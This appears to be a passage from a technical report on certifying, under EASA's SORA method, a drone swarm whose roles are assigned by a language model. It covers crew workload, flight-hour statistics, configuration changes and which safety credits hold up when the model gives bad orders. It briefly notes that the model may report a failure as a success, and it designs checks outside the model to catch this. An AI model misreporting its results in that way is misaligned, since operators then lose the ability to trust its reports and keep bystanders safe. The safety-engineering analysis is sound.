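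#### How much attention the crew has

SAIL VI is the only level at which Objective 20 requires the designer to assess the crew's workload in normal and emergency situations. At lower levels, the operator's procedures partly address workload. For procedures of medium robustness or above, EASA asks operators to spread the work evenly among the crew. It also suggests the Bedford Workload Scale, on which people rate from one to ten how much spare attention a task leaves them.

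As a rough example, suppose one person watches eight drones, looks at each for five seconds every minute, and needs 20 seconds to check a role switch against the map and the battery levels. Looking at the drones takes 40 seconds of each minute. If the model switches one role a minute, checking it takes the other 20 seconds, and the person has no time for anything else, such as a walker who appears on the footpath. With one switch every five minutes, about a quarter of the person's time is free.

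The number of drones may therefore matter less than how often they need the pilot's attention. NASA slides from a working group on flights with several drones describe the pilot as becoming a "system supervisor", who manages automation instead of controlling aircraft directly. The effect on workload is still under discussion, and the group's programme for a later meeting included a session on the "effects (or lack thereof)" of the number of drones on workload and awareness, according to NASA.

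The company can measure how well its own crew copes. In a simulator, it can mix dangerous role switches with ordinary ones and count how many the crew stops in time. To see how good the crew would have to be, suppose that one dangerous switch an hour gets past every other check, and that each one the crew misses crashes one drone. The eight drones build up eight flight hours in that time, which gives these limits:

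- At SAIL II, the crew could miss at most 8% of the dangerous switches. Supporting this with 95% confidence would take about 38 of them without a miss.
- At SAIL III, it could miss at most 0.8%, and the company would need about 375 without a miss.

A careful crew might manage the first, but the second is too much to expect of people who spend most of their time watching a system make acceptable decisions. Simulator tests will probably also overstate how well the crew performs, because people who know they are being tested are more alert to trouble than they would be after weeks of uneventful flights. In the suburb, the company would need automatic checks to reject nearly all dangerous switches before they reached the crew.

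The crew also needs information that doesn't come from the model, because the model may report a failure as a success. The crew's screen should receive positions, battery levels and radio contact status directly from the drones.

### Permission for one pilot and several drones

On EASA's application form, the operator enters the ratio of remote pilots to drones, such as 1:5, or 3:10 if three pilots share ten drones. The ratio should not exceed the limit that the drone's designer sets in the flight manual.

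If the fawn company bought eight ordinary drones whose manual assumes one pilot for each, it would have no basis for entering a pilot-to-drone ratio of 1:8. It would need either different drones or a statement from the designer that one pilot can safely control several of these drones with the company's software.

Pilots who share a swarm also need clear procedures for who is in command in each phase of flight. The company should therefore assign pilots to particular drones rather than to roles. If one pilot were responsible for the searchers and another for the relay, two drones would change pilots every time the relay changed, just when both pilots were busiest.

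European authorities differ on whether to approve flights of several drones at once under SORA. PwC Consulting's *多数機同時運航 海外調査レポート* (2025), a Japanese survey of foreign rules on such flights, found that SORA was not designed for them. Operators told PwC that Ireland approves them under SORA anyway, while Germany does not. The survey appeared in March 2025, before EASA adopted SORA 2.5. But the new version still leaves the operator and the authority to adapt the method to these flights, so the same application could easily receive different answers in different countries.

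PwC also describes the rules elsewhere:

- In Canada, one pilot may fly up to five drones within sight without a special certificate. Beyond sight, the operator needs the certificate however many drones there are. The control station must be designed for several drones, and the operator has to follow the manufacturer's instructions.
- In the United States, the rules for small drones restrict one pilot from flying several, and an operator has to apply for a waiver. Companies that deliver goods for payment need an exemption under the rules for air carriers instead. Six companies had one by February 2025, including Wing, Zipline and UPS Flight Forward.
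- Australia uses SORA and assesses each application individually. Some operators there have obtained approval for several drones.

The American exemptions require pilots to train with the highest number of drones they will be expected to handle, so a pilot who has practised with three doesn't begin work with eight. The fawn company could copy this condition.

Ljungren (2024) describes the safety case behind a waiver that the US aviation authority gave to Asylon, which operates security drones. The waiver covers flying beyond the pilot's sight and flying several drones at once. The safety case sets out the minimum equipment, the procedures, the pilots' qualifications and the company's safety management. It also includes a checklist for new locations that can be used across the country. The fawn company would need a similar checklist for each new farm.

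Japan has taken a gradual approach. NEDO's *Checklist for Obtaining Permission/Approval for Flights Involving Simultaneous Multi-UAS Operation* (2025) is mainly for operators who already have approval to fly one drone per pilot beyond the pilot's sight without assistance. The fawn company could sensibly do the same, starting with one drone, then adding a second and a relay, and learning how the crew copes before it lets the model reassign all eight drones.

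These approvals are closer to the fawn search than light shows are, because the flights need not follow a fixed script. But someone supervising ten deliveries can usually deal with one drone's problem without affecting the other nine, whereas calling back the relay drone in the fawn search can cut off three others. A ratio of 1:8 doesn't show this dependence or how often the model changes the drones' roles. EASA's form has no field for the number of role changes, so the authority would have to ask for it separately.

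## Whether flight hours can stand in for predicting behaviour

A pilot-to-drone ratio reveals little about the swarm, so the authority could also ask for a record of safe flights. If eight drones fly for long enough without a loss of control, perhaps nobody has to predict which roles the language model will choose. Under SORA's functional test-based evidence route, failure-free flight hours replace some of the usual evidence.

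### What the hours count towards

EASA sets a minimum of 30 hours at SAIL I, 300 at SAIL II and 3,000 at SAIL III, all without a loss of control. It does not consider the method feasible from SAIL IV up, yet the same document inconsistently offers credit for flight hours "up to and including IV" under the objectives on procedures and crew coordination. The UK CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methodology* gives 30,000 hours for SAIL IV.

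The fawn company doesn't need any of these hours on its farmland. When a Finnish firm, Robots Expert, objected to counting hours at SAIL II, EASA replied that it prescribes no number there, according to the comment response document for EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS*. The route becomes useful at SAIL III, where the company has much more to prove.

At that level, 3,000 hours can show that the company's procedures, crew coordination and control screen are adequate. But EASA offers no such alternative under objective 5, on safe and reliable design, which is the objective that applies to the model's mistakes. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022), which explains how a designer should run the tests, accepts flight hours as only partial evidence that equipment and systems are safe. The designer needs other evidence about,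 for example, how it developed the software.

Azur Drones thought flight hours alone couldn't meet the requirements about single failures. EASA replied that after enough properly conducted hours, one could reasonably conclude that no single failure causes a loss of control, or that any such failure is rare enough to give equivalent safety. This reply is the company's best argument, because a crash counts against the swarm whatever caused it, so a long record without one is evidence about the motors, radios, crew and language model together.

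An authority might still hesitate. EASA's *Means of compliance for the design of UAS operated in SAIL III* tells applicants who want to use functional tests to ask their authority for guidance. The usual alternative is EASA's published method for objective 5. The draft of that method, *SAIL III Means of Compliance with OSO#05/10/12* (2023), did not cover artificial intelligence, which would need "particular compliance demonstration". sUAS News' *Means of compliance for the design of UAS operated in SAIL III* (2024) lists a final version for objective 5, so the company should check whether that version keeps the exclusion.

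### Why 3,000 hours

Suppose that a drone loses control at random, on average λ times per flight hour. The chance that it flies T hours without losing control is e^(−λT). An unsafe drone can therefore pass the test by luck, and the test has to be long enough to make that unlikely. For 95% confidence, a drone at the limit should have only a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3 ÷ T

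By the rule of three, after 3,000 hours without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000 hours (10⁻³ per hour), which is the limit at SAIL III. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours (10⁻⁴ per hour), it would need 30,000 hours without a failure. A single drone flying eight hours a day would take more than ten years to fly that many.

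Many commenters on EASA's draft thought 3,000 hours was too much. XSUN asked why 1,000 wasn't enough for a limit of one in 1,000, and Spain's AESA suggested 300. But a drone exactly at the limit would pass a 1,000-hour test 37% of the time and a 300-hour test 74% of the time. EASA kept 3,000 as a "nominal" figure and added ways to reduce it, such as replacing some flight hours with laboratory tests.

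The test can also fail drones that meet the requirement. A drone that loses control on average once in 3,000 hours is three times better than required, yet it has a 63% chance of failing. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to lose control on average only about once in 28,000 hours.

### Moving up a level

An operator can also use its flight hours to expand an existing authorisation, a process EASA calls reliability growth. In EASA's example, an operator is authorised at SAIL II to fly over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, it could be allowed to fly at SAIL III over areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, with all other conditions unchanged. The operator has to show that the more populated areas bring no new hazards, or that it has addressed them through tests or analysis.

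The fawn company could use this to move from fields with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre to fields with up to 500. That would raise its ground risk class from 3 to 4 and its SAIL from II to III, though the drones would do the same job over the same kind of land. Searching for lost dogs in a suburb would be a bigger change, because houses block radio signals and the model would receive reports about streets and gardens instead of long grass. The company could keep some credit for its motors and batteries, but would need new tests of how the model assigns roles there.

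The hours would also take a long time to collect. If the mowing season allows 40 flights of two hours each, eight drones would log 640 flight hours a year and reach 3,000 in the fifth season. EASA lets authorities accept hours pooled between operators whose drone configurations, procedures and training are equivalent. Five companies like this one could finish in one season, but they would all have to use the same language model with the same prompt.

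The operators would also need a much safer swarm than their current authorisation requires. Drones that just met the SAIL II loss-of-control limit would lose control about 30 times in 3,000 flight hours.

### Whether the tests cover the right situations

EASA requires the tests to cover everything the operator intends to do, including the "corners" of the drone's operating envelope. For an ordinary drone, a corner is a combination of extremes, such as the heaviest load in the strongest permitted wind. If six quantities each have a highest and a lowest value, the drone has 2⁶ = 64 corners, and a test pilot can fly them all.

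Text has no highest and lowest values. The company could test the longest prompt, or a prompt in which every battery is low, but neither is necessarily harder for the model than a routine message with an unusual word. Good answers to both would also not show how the model handles other prompts.

The company could reply that it doesn't need to find every difficult prompt. At one role decision a minute, 375 hours of swarm flight produce 22,500 decisions, and difficult situations appear among them as often as they do in real work. A situation too rare to appear in the tests will also be rare afterwards. The rule of three covers all the situations together, including those nobody thought of.

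This is a good reply as long as the work stays the same. Suppose the model makes a dangerous mistake whenever a wood cuts three drones off from the van, and one drone crashes each time. On the open fields where the company tests, this happens once in 10,000 flight hours, so the swarm has a 74% chance of flying 3,000 hours without the mistake. If the company moves to a valley full of small woods, the same situation might arise once in 100 flight hours, which is ten times the limit at SAIL III.

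An authority could therefore limit the authorisation to conditions like those in the test flights. To make this possible, the company would have to log more than the hours of each flight. It would also need the model's prompts and answers, how many drones depended on a relay, how often messages arrived late, and how many drones were low on battery. If only four of the 375 swarm hours involved a relay behind a wood, the authority would know it had very little evidence about that situation.

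The flight hours also test the crew in the van. EASA tells applicants to allow for operators who use pilots with limited experience, so the company shouldn't collect all its hours with the controller's engineers as pilots. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked whether the tests should use the highest permitted ratio of drones to pilots, EASA answered that the standard it refers to, ASTM F3478, already includes this ratio in the testing. Hours flown with one pilot per drone would therefore be poor evidence for a swarm that will fly with one pilot for all eight drones.

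### Eight drones that share one model

The five-season estimate counts each hour of swarm flight as eight flight hours. This is reasonable for motors, which mostly fail separately, but not for a language model that gives orders to every drone.

The draft of EASA's 2022 document assumed "statistical independence of experiments", meaning that what happens in one flight hour doesn't affect the odds in another. When OTLE, a commenter, asked for an explanation, EASA replied that it had meant the binomial distribution, and changed the wording. But the binomial distribution also depends on independence, and the final version says that applicants don't have to demonstrate it. A company could therefore claim eight flight hours for each hour an eight-drone swarm flies, without explaining why a bad decision by the model would affect only one drone.

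A common approximation shows how much this could matter. Let ρ be the correlation between the drones' failures, from 0 if they fail independently to 1 if they always fail together. The amount of independent evidence from N drones is then roughly that of

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) drones

The table applies this to eight drones that need 3,000 effective flight hours. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured ρ for this swarm.

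| Correlation ρ | Effective number of drones | Hours of swarm flight needed | Mowing seasons, at 80 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 375 | About 5 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | About 640 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | About 1,690 | 21 |
| 1 | 1 | 3,000 | 38 |

Statisticians use this formula for averages, and between the two extremes it may be too strict for a test with no failures. Suppose half of each drone's failures affect the whole swarm and half affect only that drone, so that ρ is 0.5. If each drone fails at rate λ, the swarm's total failure rate is 0.5λ + 8 × 0.5λ = 4.5λ. The company would need 3,000 ÷ 4.5, or about 670 hours of swarm flight, to support the limit for each drone. But it would still need 3,000 hours to show, without assuming anything about ρ, that all eight drones fail together less than once in 1,000 hours.

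The simplest solution is for the company to count drone hours for motors, batteries and other parts that fail independently, and swarm hours for the language model and everything else the drones share.

Even swarm hours can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the company fixes the model's random choices and flies the same search over the same field every morning, the model may receive nearly the same prompts each time. The hundredth flight would still help show that the motors were wearing well, but it would add very little evidence about how the model behaves.

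### What counts as a change

Flight hours are evidence only about the system that flew them. EASA tells applicants to freeze the configuration before testing starts, and warns that a later change might invalidate the hours already flown.

SORA's safety objective 2 requires the designer to control the drone's configuration, starting at SAIL III. Objective 7, which applies at every SAIL, requires the operator to check the configuration periodically. At SAIL II, the operator therefore has to check its drones against a configuration that objective 2 does not require the designer to control.

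EASA's *SAIL III Means of Compliance with OSO#2* (2025), a draft, describes what the designer should do after each change to hardware or software:

1. Give the new configuration its own identifier, and record what changed and why.
2. Decide whether the change could affect compliance with any of the SAIL III design requirements.
3. Check the affected requirements again and update the evidence.

In step 2, the designer has to consider that new software may affect functions that nobody meant to change. This is hard to rule out for a language model. Engineers who replace a radio can work out which other parts depend on it, but a new sentence in the prompt could affect any decision the model makes. AeroWeaver's scores fell when Lou and colleagues paraphrased its mission text.

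Larger changes require a new identifier for the drone type and a complete new declaration. The draft lists the parameters that trigger this, including the maximum number of drones that one control unit may command, so adding a ninth drone to the swarm would require a new declaration. Replacing the language model could easily matter more for this swarm, but it is not on the list. It might therefore count as an ordinary software change unless it also required a safety-related change to the flight manual.

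#### Evidence that behaviour varies

A short test record proves little about a language model. In tests by Iannoli and colleagues, GLM 4.7 succeeded in all ten runs of one mission, which shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate on that mission is below about 26%.

The wide gaps between the six models are also a reason for an authority not to count one model's flight hours towards another just because both can carry out the same instructions. The gaps don't show how much a routine update would matter, because the six were separate models rather than versions of one model.

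#### Whether the count starts again

The FAA asked EASA whether every design change would reset the count of flight hours to zero. It added that makers of small drones change their designs constantly, so a later model soon replaces any "frozen" one. EASA answered that most changes don't require another 3,000 hours. The designer does extra tests, which need not all be flights, and then continues the count from where it stopped. In extreme cases, the extra tests would amount to starting again.

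How much extra testing EASA requires after a failure depends partly on how well the designer has explained the cause. If a motor overheated because of a blocked vent, the designer can enlarge the vent and test it. But the designer may never find out why the language model chose the wrong relay, and adding "never release a relay early" to the prompt might correct that case while changing the model's behaviour in others.

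EASA doesn't explain how to apply this to a language model, but an authority could reasonably treat the company's changes as follows.

| Change | Reasonable treatment of earlier hours |
|---|---|
| A different model, or new weights (the numerical settings from training) | Start the model's count again, but keep the hours for motors and batteries |
| A reworded prompt or an extra role | Repeat the simulated tests and fly some more, and start again if many decisions differ |
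| A different temperature or other sampling setting | The same as for a new prompt |
| A stricter rule in the safety layer | Test the new rule, and keep the hours if it only makes the layer reject more orders safely |
| An unannounced update by the provider | Give no credit for hours after the last date on which the company can identify the version |

This gives the company a reason to use the safety layer to correct mistakes where it can, because a rule about releasing relays doesn't change the model or its prompt.

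The hardest case is a rented model that runs on a provider's servers. EASA treats the drone's command unit as part of the design, but not external services or their infrastructure. The company might argue that the model is an external service, so updating it doesn't change the design. An authority shouldn't accept this, since the model chooses the same roles wherever it runs.

The company could check for unannounced updates by giving the model 500 fixed prompts before each day's flying and comparing the answers with earlier ones. At two seconds per answer, this test would take about 17 minutes. It would almost certainly detect an update that changed one answer in 100. If an update changed only one in 10,000, the test would miss it 95% of the time, and a rare change could still be dangerous. Keeping a fixed copy of the model is much safer.

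### What simulation can add

Simulation suits a language model better than it suits a motor, because the company can connect the actual model to the simulator instead of a description of it. The model receives the same kind of text it would receive in flight, and only the drones, radio links and surroundings are simulated. At two seconds per decision, the model could make the 180,000 decisions required for 3,000 hours of swarm flight in a little over four days.

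Under SORA, the company can't automatically count those days as 3,000 flight hours. EASA allows ground or laboratory tests to replace some of the flight hours, but the applicant has to show that the tests give at least as much confidence in the design as flying would, and EASA has to agree to the replacement.

EASA sets similar conditions when an operator uses simulation to show that its contingency and emergency procedures work. At SAIL II, the operator has to prove that the simulation represents the real operation well enough for its purpose. From SAIL III up, the authority or a body it designates also has to validate the simulation. Designers who use simulation as evidence for equipment have to justify the simulated environment.

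The company could do this by comparing its simulator with real flights. Crashes are too rare for a useful comparison, but orders that the safety layer rejects should be more common. Suppose the layer rejects 20 of every 1,000 orders in the field and only five in the simulator. The simulator is probably too easy, perhaps because its radio messages always arrive on time, and the company should correct it before claiming credit. Similar rates would be encouraging, but the company should also check that the layer rejects orders for the same reasons in both.

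The company could also collect real prompts cheaply by letting the model suggest roles during flights in which a person or a simple program makes the decisions. The model would receive real battery readings and late messages but couldn't crash anything. These flights wouldn't show how one bad decision leads to the next, because the drones never carry out the model's suggestions. The company could study that in the simulator, starting from situations recorded in the field.

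The company can also cause rare problems on purpose, for example by switching off the relay's radio while three drones are behind the wood. EASA calls this induced-failure testing. The company passes if nobody loses control and no drone escapes, and a pass might help with objective 5 and containment. Authorities are still working out how to run such tests, so for now an operator has to propose them case by case. Twenty induced relay failures over a closed field, with the real model giving the orders, would probably be better evidence of how the swarm behaves when the relay fails than hundreds of uneventful hours over open grass.

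## Which mitigations can be credited, and what the safety case would say

Switching off the relay's radio on purpose shows whether the swarm can cope without a relay. The company could examine every safety measure in its application similarly, by asking whether it would still work if the language model gave a terrible order. An authority should rely largely on the answer when deciding whether to credit a measure, whether the credit is a lower ground risk score, a lower air risk class or support for one of the safety objectives.

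### A test for credit

A measure deserves credit if it still works when the model makes its worst permitted choice. A permitted choice is any order the drones would carry out once it had been through every check outside the model. With no checks, the worst permitted choice might be to fly at top speed to a school playground. If the autopilot rejects every destination outside the fields, the worst choice is to fly somewhere inside them, such as the footpath.

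This test is inferred from SORA's robustness rules, which grade a measure at the lower of its integrity and its assurance. SORA does not state the test itself. If a measure works only when the model behaves well, its integrity depends on what the model does, and its assurance can be no better than the evidence about the model's behavior. EASA comes closest when it says, in a note on parachutes and similar devices, that no single failure should both cause a loss of control and make the device less effective. The test extends this idea to bad orders, which may not count as failures.

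The company could object that the test is too strict. SORA gives one point for removing about 90% of the risk, so a measure can fail occasionally and still qualify. Suppose the company tells the model to keep away from people, and the model does so in all 30 realistic simulated encounters. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that the instruction fails less than 10% of the time, which looks like enough for one point.

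But this assumes that the instruction fails independently of whatever causes the crash. Suppose half of all crashes come from motors and batteries, and the instruction removes 90% of the danger in those. The other half come from the model's own bad orders, and in those cases the model ignores the instruction too. The remaining risk is

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55

so the instruction removes only 45% of the risk. A parachute with its own trigger could open in both kinds of crash. The company could still try to earn the point by studying how the model behaves on flights that go wrong, but it would then be assuring the model after all.

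The test gives these verdicts.

| Measure | Verdict | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Flying only at quiet hours | Creditable | The crew decides when to take off and land |
| Light, slow drones | Creditable | No order can change a drone's weight or raise its top speed |
| Termination system that triggers itself at the boundary | Creditable | It has its own position data and takes no orders from the model |
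| Sheltering | Creditable on conditions | Fixed no-fly areas must cover places where people gather outdoors |
| Ground observation | Creditable on conditions | A person must be able to move the drone away without the model |
| Parachute | Creditable on conditions | It needs its own trigger, and a fixed minimum height so that it has time to open |
| No-fly polygon (geofence) | Creditable on conditions | The model must have no command that edits or disables it |
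| Reserved airspace | Creditable on conditions | An automatic boundary must keep every drone inside it |
| Airspace observers | Creditable on conditions | An automatic boundary must keep every drone within an observer's sight |
| Detect-and-avoid | Creditable on conditions | The order to descend must bypass the model and block its later orders |
| Safety layer | Creditable on conditions | The company must verify it, and the credit covers only the dangers in its rules |
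| Crew's command to halt | Creditable on conditions | It must reach every drone directly, and the crew must notice the danger in time |
| Written procedures for role changes | Creditable on conditions | The crew or the drones must be able to follow them without the model |
| Service agreement for a cloud model | Not creditable for the model's choices | It covers speed and availability, not whether the roles are safe |
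| Telling the model to avoid crowds | Not creditable | The model may ignore the instruction in the same flights in which it gives bad orders |
| The model's checks on its own orders | Not creditable | One mistake can affect both the order and the check |

### Credits on the ground

The fawn company needs no ground credits for the farmland. The ground risk class there is 3, and lowering it to 2 would leave the operation at SAIL II unless the company also reserved the airspace. The credits matter more in the suburb and the city. SORA's Annex B, as published by EASA, sets the conditions for claiming them.

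To get one point for sheltering, the company must fly the drones over an area of mostly buildings, where the vast majority of people are likely to be indoors. EASA cites a review by Diffey (2010), which found that people generally spend at most 10% of their time outside. The company must also declare that each drone weighs less than 25 kilograms, because a drone that light will not normally break through a roof, though tents and glass roofs are exceptions. To get a second point, the company must restrict its flying hours and provide evidence that even more people are indoors at those times.

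The model can't bring people outdoors, but it can send a drone to places where people are already outside. The company should therefore set fixed no-fly areas over parks, playgrounds and markets, although this would make it harder to search for lost dogs there.

To get credit for operational restrictions, the company has to show that its chosen times and places reduce the number of people at risk by about 90% for one point, or 99% for two. It could use a survey or earlier flights as evidence, provided the authority accepts the data. The company can't combine this credit with two points for sheltering, because that would count the same quiet hours twice.

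Ground observation earns a point if the crew can watch most of the ground under the drones and steer them away from people. EASA lets authorities accept cameras for this, and the fawn drones already carry thermal cameras that show people as well as animals. However, EASA expects the remote pilot to adjust the flight path, so the claim fails if the images go only to the language model. The company has a reasonable claim if they go to a person who can move the drones, although somebody would have to watch eight video feeds.

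#### Parachutes and lighter drones

A device that softens the impact must also cut the risk by about 90% to earn one point. SORA assumes that most impacts are deadly, so the designer could aim for an impact with about a 10% chance of killing the person hit. According to research cited by EASA, this corresponds to a 30% chance of serious injury. The device must still work after the probable failures that could cause a crash, and it must not make the operation less safe if it opens by accident.

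A parachute also drifts with the wind. EASA's formula for the ground risk buffer is

buffer = speed × opening time + wind speed × height ÷ rate of descent

A drone flying at 10 metres per second, 100 metres up, travels 10 metres in the one second its parachute takes to open. If it then descends at 5 metres per second in a wind of 8 metres per second, it drifts for 20 seconds, so the buffer is 10 + 8 × 20 = 170 metres. Without the parachute, the usual buffer would be about 100 metres.

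Using lighter drones is simpler because no safety device has to activate. EASA accepts that a drone weighing at most 900 grams, with a top speed of at most 19 metres per second, meets the design evidence requirement for medium robustness, which is enough for one point. Such a drone may not be able to carry a thermal camera, two radios and a termination system.

If the company managed it, the ground risk class in the suburb would fall from 5 to 4 with sheltering and to 3 with the lighter drones. Adding airspace observers would put the operation at SAIL II, like the farm. If both ground credits were sound, a crash would be no more likely to kill somebody than one on the farmland. But at SAIL II the company normally does not have to prove that it meets objective 5, so claiming the credits would also spare it most questions about the language model. An authority therefore has a good reason to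 check the credits carefully.

### An instruction and a fixed boundary

Suppose a farmhouse stands in the middle of the search area. The company could write "do not fly near the house" in the prompt, or draw a polygon around the house that the autopilot will not enter. EASA requires an excluded area inside the flight geography to have its own contingency volume and ground risk buffer, as the outer boundary does.

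EASA's standard values give the following contingency distance for a multirotor flying at 10 metres per second:

- 3 metres for satellite positioning errors
- 3 metres for errors in holding position
- 1 metre for errors in the map
- 10 metres for a one-second reaction
- 5 metres for braking.

The total is 22 metres. The buffer adds 100 metres under the 1:1 principle, or about 45 metres if the company calculates how the drone would fall. For a house 20 metres across, the drones would have to stay off about 5.5 hectares of land with the larger buffer, or about 1.9 hectares with the smaller one.

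The safety case also has to assume the worst choice the model is permitted to make. If the model can order a speed of 25 metres per second, the drone needs 64 metres instead of 22 to react and stop, and if its motors stop, it lands 113 metres beyond that point. The polygon is then much too small, so the autopilot has to enforce the speed limit as well as the boundary.

A model with camera reports might avoid a group of walkers that a fixed polygon can't follow. The company can therefore keep the instruction in the prompt as an extra precaution, as long as its safety case doesn't rely on it.

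The safety layer helps keep losses of control below the rate for the SAIL, the termination system supports containment, and the halt command is part of the contingency procedures. None of them lowers the ground risk score.

### Keeping clear of crewed aircraft

The UK CAA's *Annex C* describes strategic measures as those applied before take-off to control which types of crewed aircraft the drones meet, how often they meet them, or how long the drones are exposed. A role switch during the flight therefore can't be a strategic measure, however well the model avoids busy airspace. JARUS likewise classes separation and collision avoidance as tactical.

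On EASA's compliance form, strategic measures can lower the air risk class from ARC-d to ARC-c or ARC-b, or from ARC-c to ARC-b, but never to ARC-a. To reach ARC-a, the fawn company could ask for a temporary reserved zone, which keeps other aircraft out. The company would still have to keep its own drones inside the zone, so the automatic boundary needs a ceiling as well as sides.

#### How far an observer can see

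Airspace observers are harder to use than they first appear. EASA offers a formula for how far away a person can see a multirotor well enough to tell which way it is facing:

distance in metres = 327 × width of the drone in metres + 20

For a drone 60 centimetres across, this is 216 metres. One observer could therefore cover about 0.15 square kilometres. A search area of 3 square kilometres would need more than 20 observers, and a few observers at the edges of the fields would leave most of that area uncovered.

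The company could instead search one small block at a time and move two or three observers along with the swarm. The autopilots would have to keep all eight drones inside the current block. If the observers' positions were given only in the model's prompt, the model could send a drone out of their sight, and the company would lose the basis for the credit.

#### Detect-and-avoid

Without observers, the company needs another way to avoid aircraft. JARUS's *Anexo D Evaluacion del riesgo de colision de mitigaciones tacticas* (2024) describes a tactical mitigation as a feedback loop that runs after take-off and uses live information about aircraft in conflict to change their paths. The company could divide the five functions as follows.

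| Function | How the swarm could perform it without the model |
|---|---|
| Detect | A receiver in the van picks up position signals from aircraft |
| Decide | The pilot applies a fixed distance at which the drones must descend |
| Command | One button sends the order to all eight drones directly |
| Execute | Each drone descends to its own low height |
| Feedback | The screen shows the heights that the drones report, and the pilot repeats the order if one hasn't descended |

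Suppose the receiver detects a helicopter 5 kilometres away, approaching at 60 metres per second. It will arrive in 83 seconds. Drones that descend at 3 metres per second need 27 seconds to go from 100 metres to 20, so the pilot has just under a minute to decide and send the order.

After the drones have descended, the model might send one back up to act as a relay while the helicopter is overhead. The software should therefore ignore all the model's orders until the pilot ends the avoidance manoeuvre.

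### Radio links, cloud services and written procedures

Objective 6 covers the radio link that controls the drones and any other link the flight needs for safety. EASA wants a list of these links, their required and actual performance, and the frequencies they use. At SAIL II and III, the company may use unlicensed frequencies with protection against interference, and a weak-signal alert can be enough to monitor the link.

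Eight drones and a van have 36 possible links between them. If any drone can become the relay, almost any of those links could become necessary for safety during the flight. Relaying also makes a connection less reliable. If two links each work 99% of the time and fail independently, a message that needs both gets through about 98% of the time.

The company can simplify this by using the relay only for search data and sending safety commands over a separate, slower radio that reaches every drone directly, including those behind the wood. Then only eight links are essential, and they stay the same whatever roles the model assigns. An authority should credit this arrangement, but not one in which the crew's ability to stop a drone depends on the model's choice of relay.

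#### A model in the cloud

Objective 13 applies to external services necessary for safety, which EASA defines as those whose loss would directly lead to a loss of control. If the model runs on a provider's servers and the drones fly home safely when its answers stop, the company can argue that the model is not such a service. This is a good argument about outages, because an outage would only stop the search. A provider that guarantees 99.9% availability could be offline for about five minutes in an 80-hour mowing season.

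The safety layer has to deal with wrong answers separately, since the service is still running when it gives them. A service agreement can still help by requiring the provider to give notice before it changes the model. EASA expects the safety portfolio to refer to any agreement for an outside service and to describe the service's functions, limits and performance.

#### Procedures for changes nobody listed

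Objective 8 requires written procedures for normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The company can't write one for every role switch, but it can write procedures for the results of a bad switch. For example:

- If a searcher loses contact with the relay, it returns automatically at its own height, and the crew freezes all other roles.
- If the swarm has no leader for 15 seconds, the crew halts every drone and assigns a leader by hand.
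- If a drone enters the contingency volume, it stops there, and the pilot brings it back before the model may give another order.
- If the crew can't tell what a drone is doing, it halts the swarm and lands the drones one at a time.

The crew can follow all of these procedures without knowing why the model made the switch. EASA recommends working out how each outside system can deteriorate, how to detect the deterioration and what to do next. The company could treat the language model the same way.

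### A safety portfolio for the farmland

SORA ends with a comprehensive safety portfolio, which EASA calls a "structured argument" supported by evidence. The portfolio describes the operation and sets out the safety claims, the requirements that follow from them, and the evidence that the company meets those requirements. A compliance matrix lists each requirement, its robustness, and the document and page where the authority can find the evidence.

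The company's top claim could be that eight drones can search these fields within the limits for SAIL II, whatever permitted roles and destinations the language model chooses. Seven smaller claims would support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The operation is at SAIL II | Population map, airspace chart and a drawing of the volumes and buffer | A house missing from the map |
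| The drones stay inside the buffer | Boundary tests and termination tests | Interference that misleads both satellite receivers |
| The drones rarely crash inside the fields | Tests of the safety layer, records for motors and batteries, and a written explanation of the novel design | Dangerous orders that nobody thought to test |
| The crew can stop the search without the model | Flight tests of the halt and return procedures, and simulator results | A crew that notices the danger too late |
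| The drones keep clear of crewed aircraft | Receiver tests and timed descents of all eight drones | Aircraft that transmit no position |
| A lost link or a silent model doesn't cause a loss of control | A radio survey, and tests with the relay and the model switched off | Weaker signals when the trees are in full leaf |
| The swarm that flies is the one the company tested | Version numbers for the model, prompt and safety layer, checked before each flight | A change that the model's provider didn't announce |

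At SAIL II, the company has to show compliance with 11 of the 17 safety objectives, ten at low robustness and one, on procedures, at medium. The matrix has no row for the language model, which would most obviously belong under objective 5, where the form has a "not required" box. A company that ticked the box and wrote nothing more could submit a portfolio that looks complete but hardly mentions the model controlling the swarm. EASA's note on novel designs gives the authority a reason to ask for more.

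EASA recommends discussing the scores and claims with the authority before collecting the evidence. The company should use this meeting to agree that a valid but dangerous order counts as a failure, and to settle which measures the authority will credit. Otherwise the company might spend a season testing a relay system that the authority then rejects.

#### The weakest link

The claim that drones rarely crash inside the fields is the hardest to support. If motor, battery and radio failures and crew mistakes cause half of the losses of control that SAIL II allows, bad orders can cause at most one per 200 flight hours. On the earlier worst-case assumption that every role order is dangerous, the layer could then miss at most one order in 1,500, instead of one in 750, and the company would need to test it on 4,500 dangerous orders without a miss.

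The company could still be wrong if those tests left out a whole type of danger, such as hovering over a walker. If the true rate of crashes from bad orders were ten times higher than claimed, the drones would lose control 5.5 times in 100 flight hours. At 50 people per square kilometre, this would cause about 18 deaths per million flight hours, against a target of fewer than one. This estimate is very pessimistic because it assumes that every order is dangerous, but the company has no good way to work out how pessimistic it is.

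The best remedy is probably to close the footpath and keep bystanders out of the fields and the buffer during the search. The model can't reopen the path, so closing it protects people even from dangers the tests didn't cover. If the company can't close it, recording the roles the model suggests during ordinary flights could show which types of bad order the tests missed.

### What the suburb would add

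If the company flies heavier drones, claims the sheltering credit and uses observers, the search for lost dogs is at SAIL III. The company then has to show that it meets 16 of the 17 objectives, including objective 5, and the authority has to audit the company before the first flight.

The authority, or a body it designates, also has to validate the procedures and the tests that support them. During the flight, the company must monitor any outside service that the swarm needs for safety. If we again assume that bad orders may cause half of the permitted losses of control, the safety layer can miss at most one dangerous order in 15,000. Demonstrating this would take 45,000 test orders without a miss.

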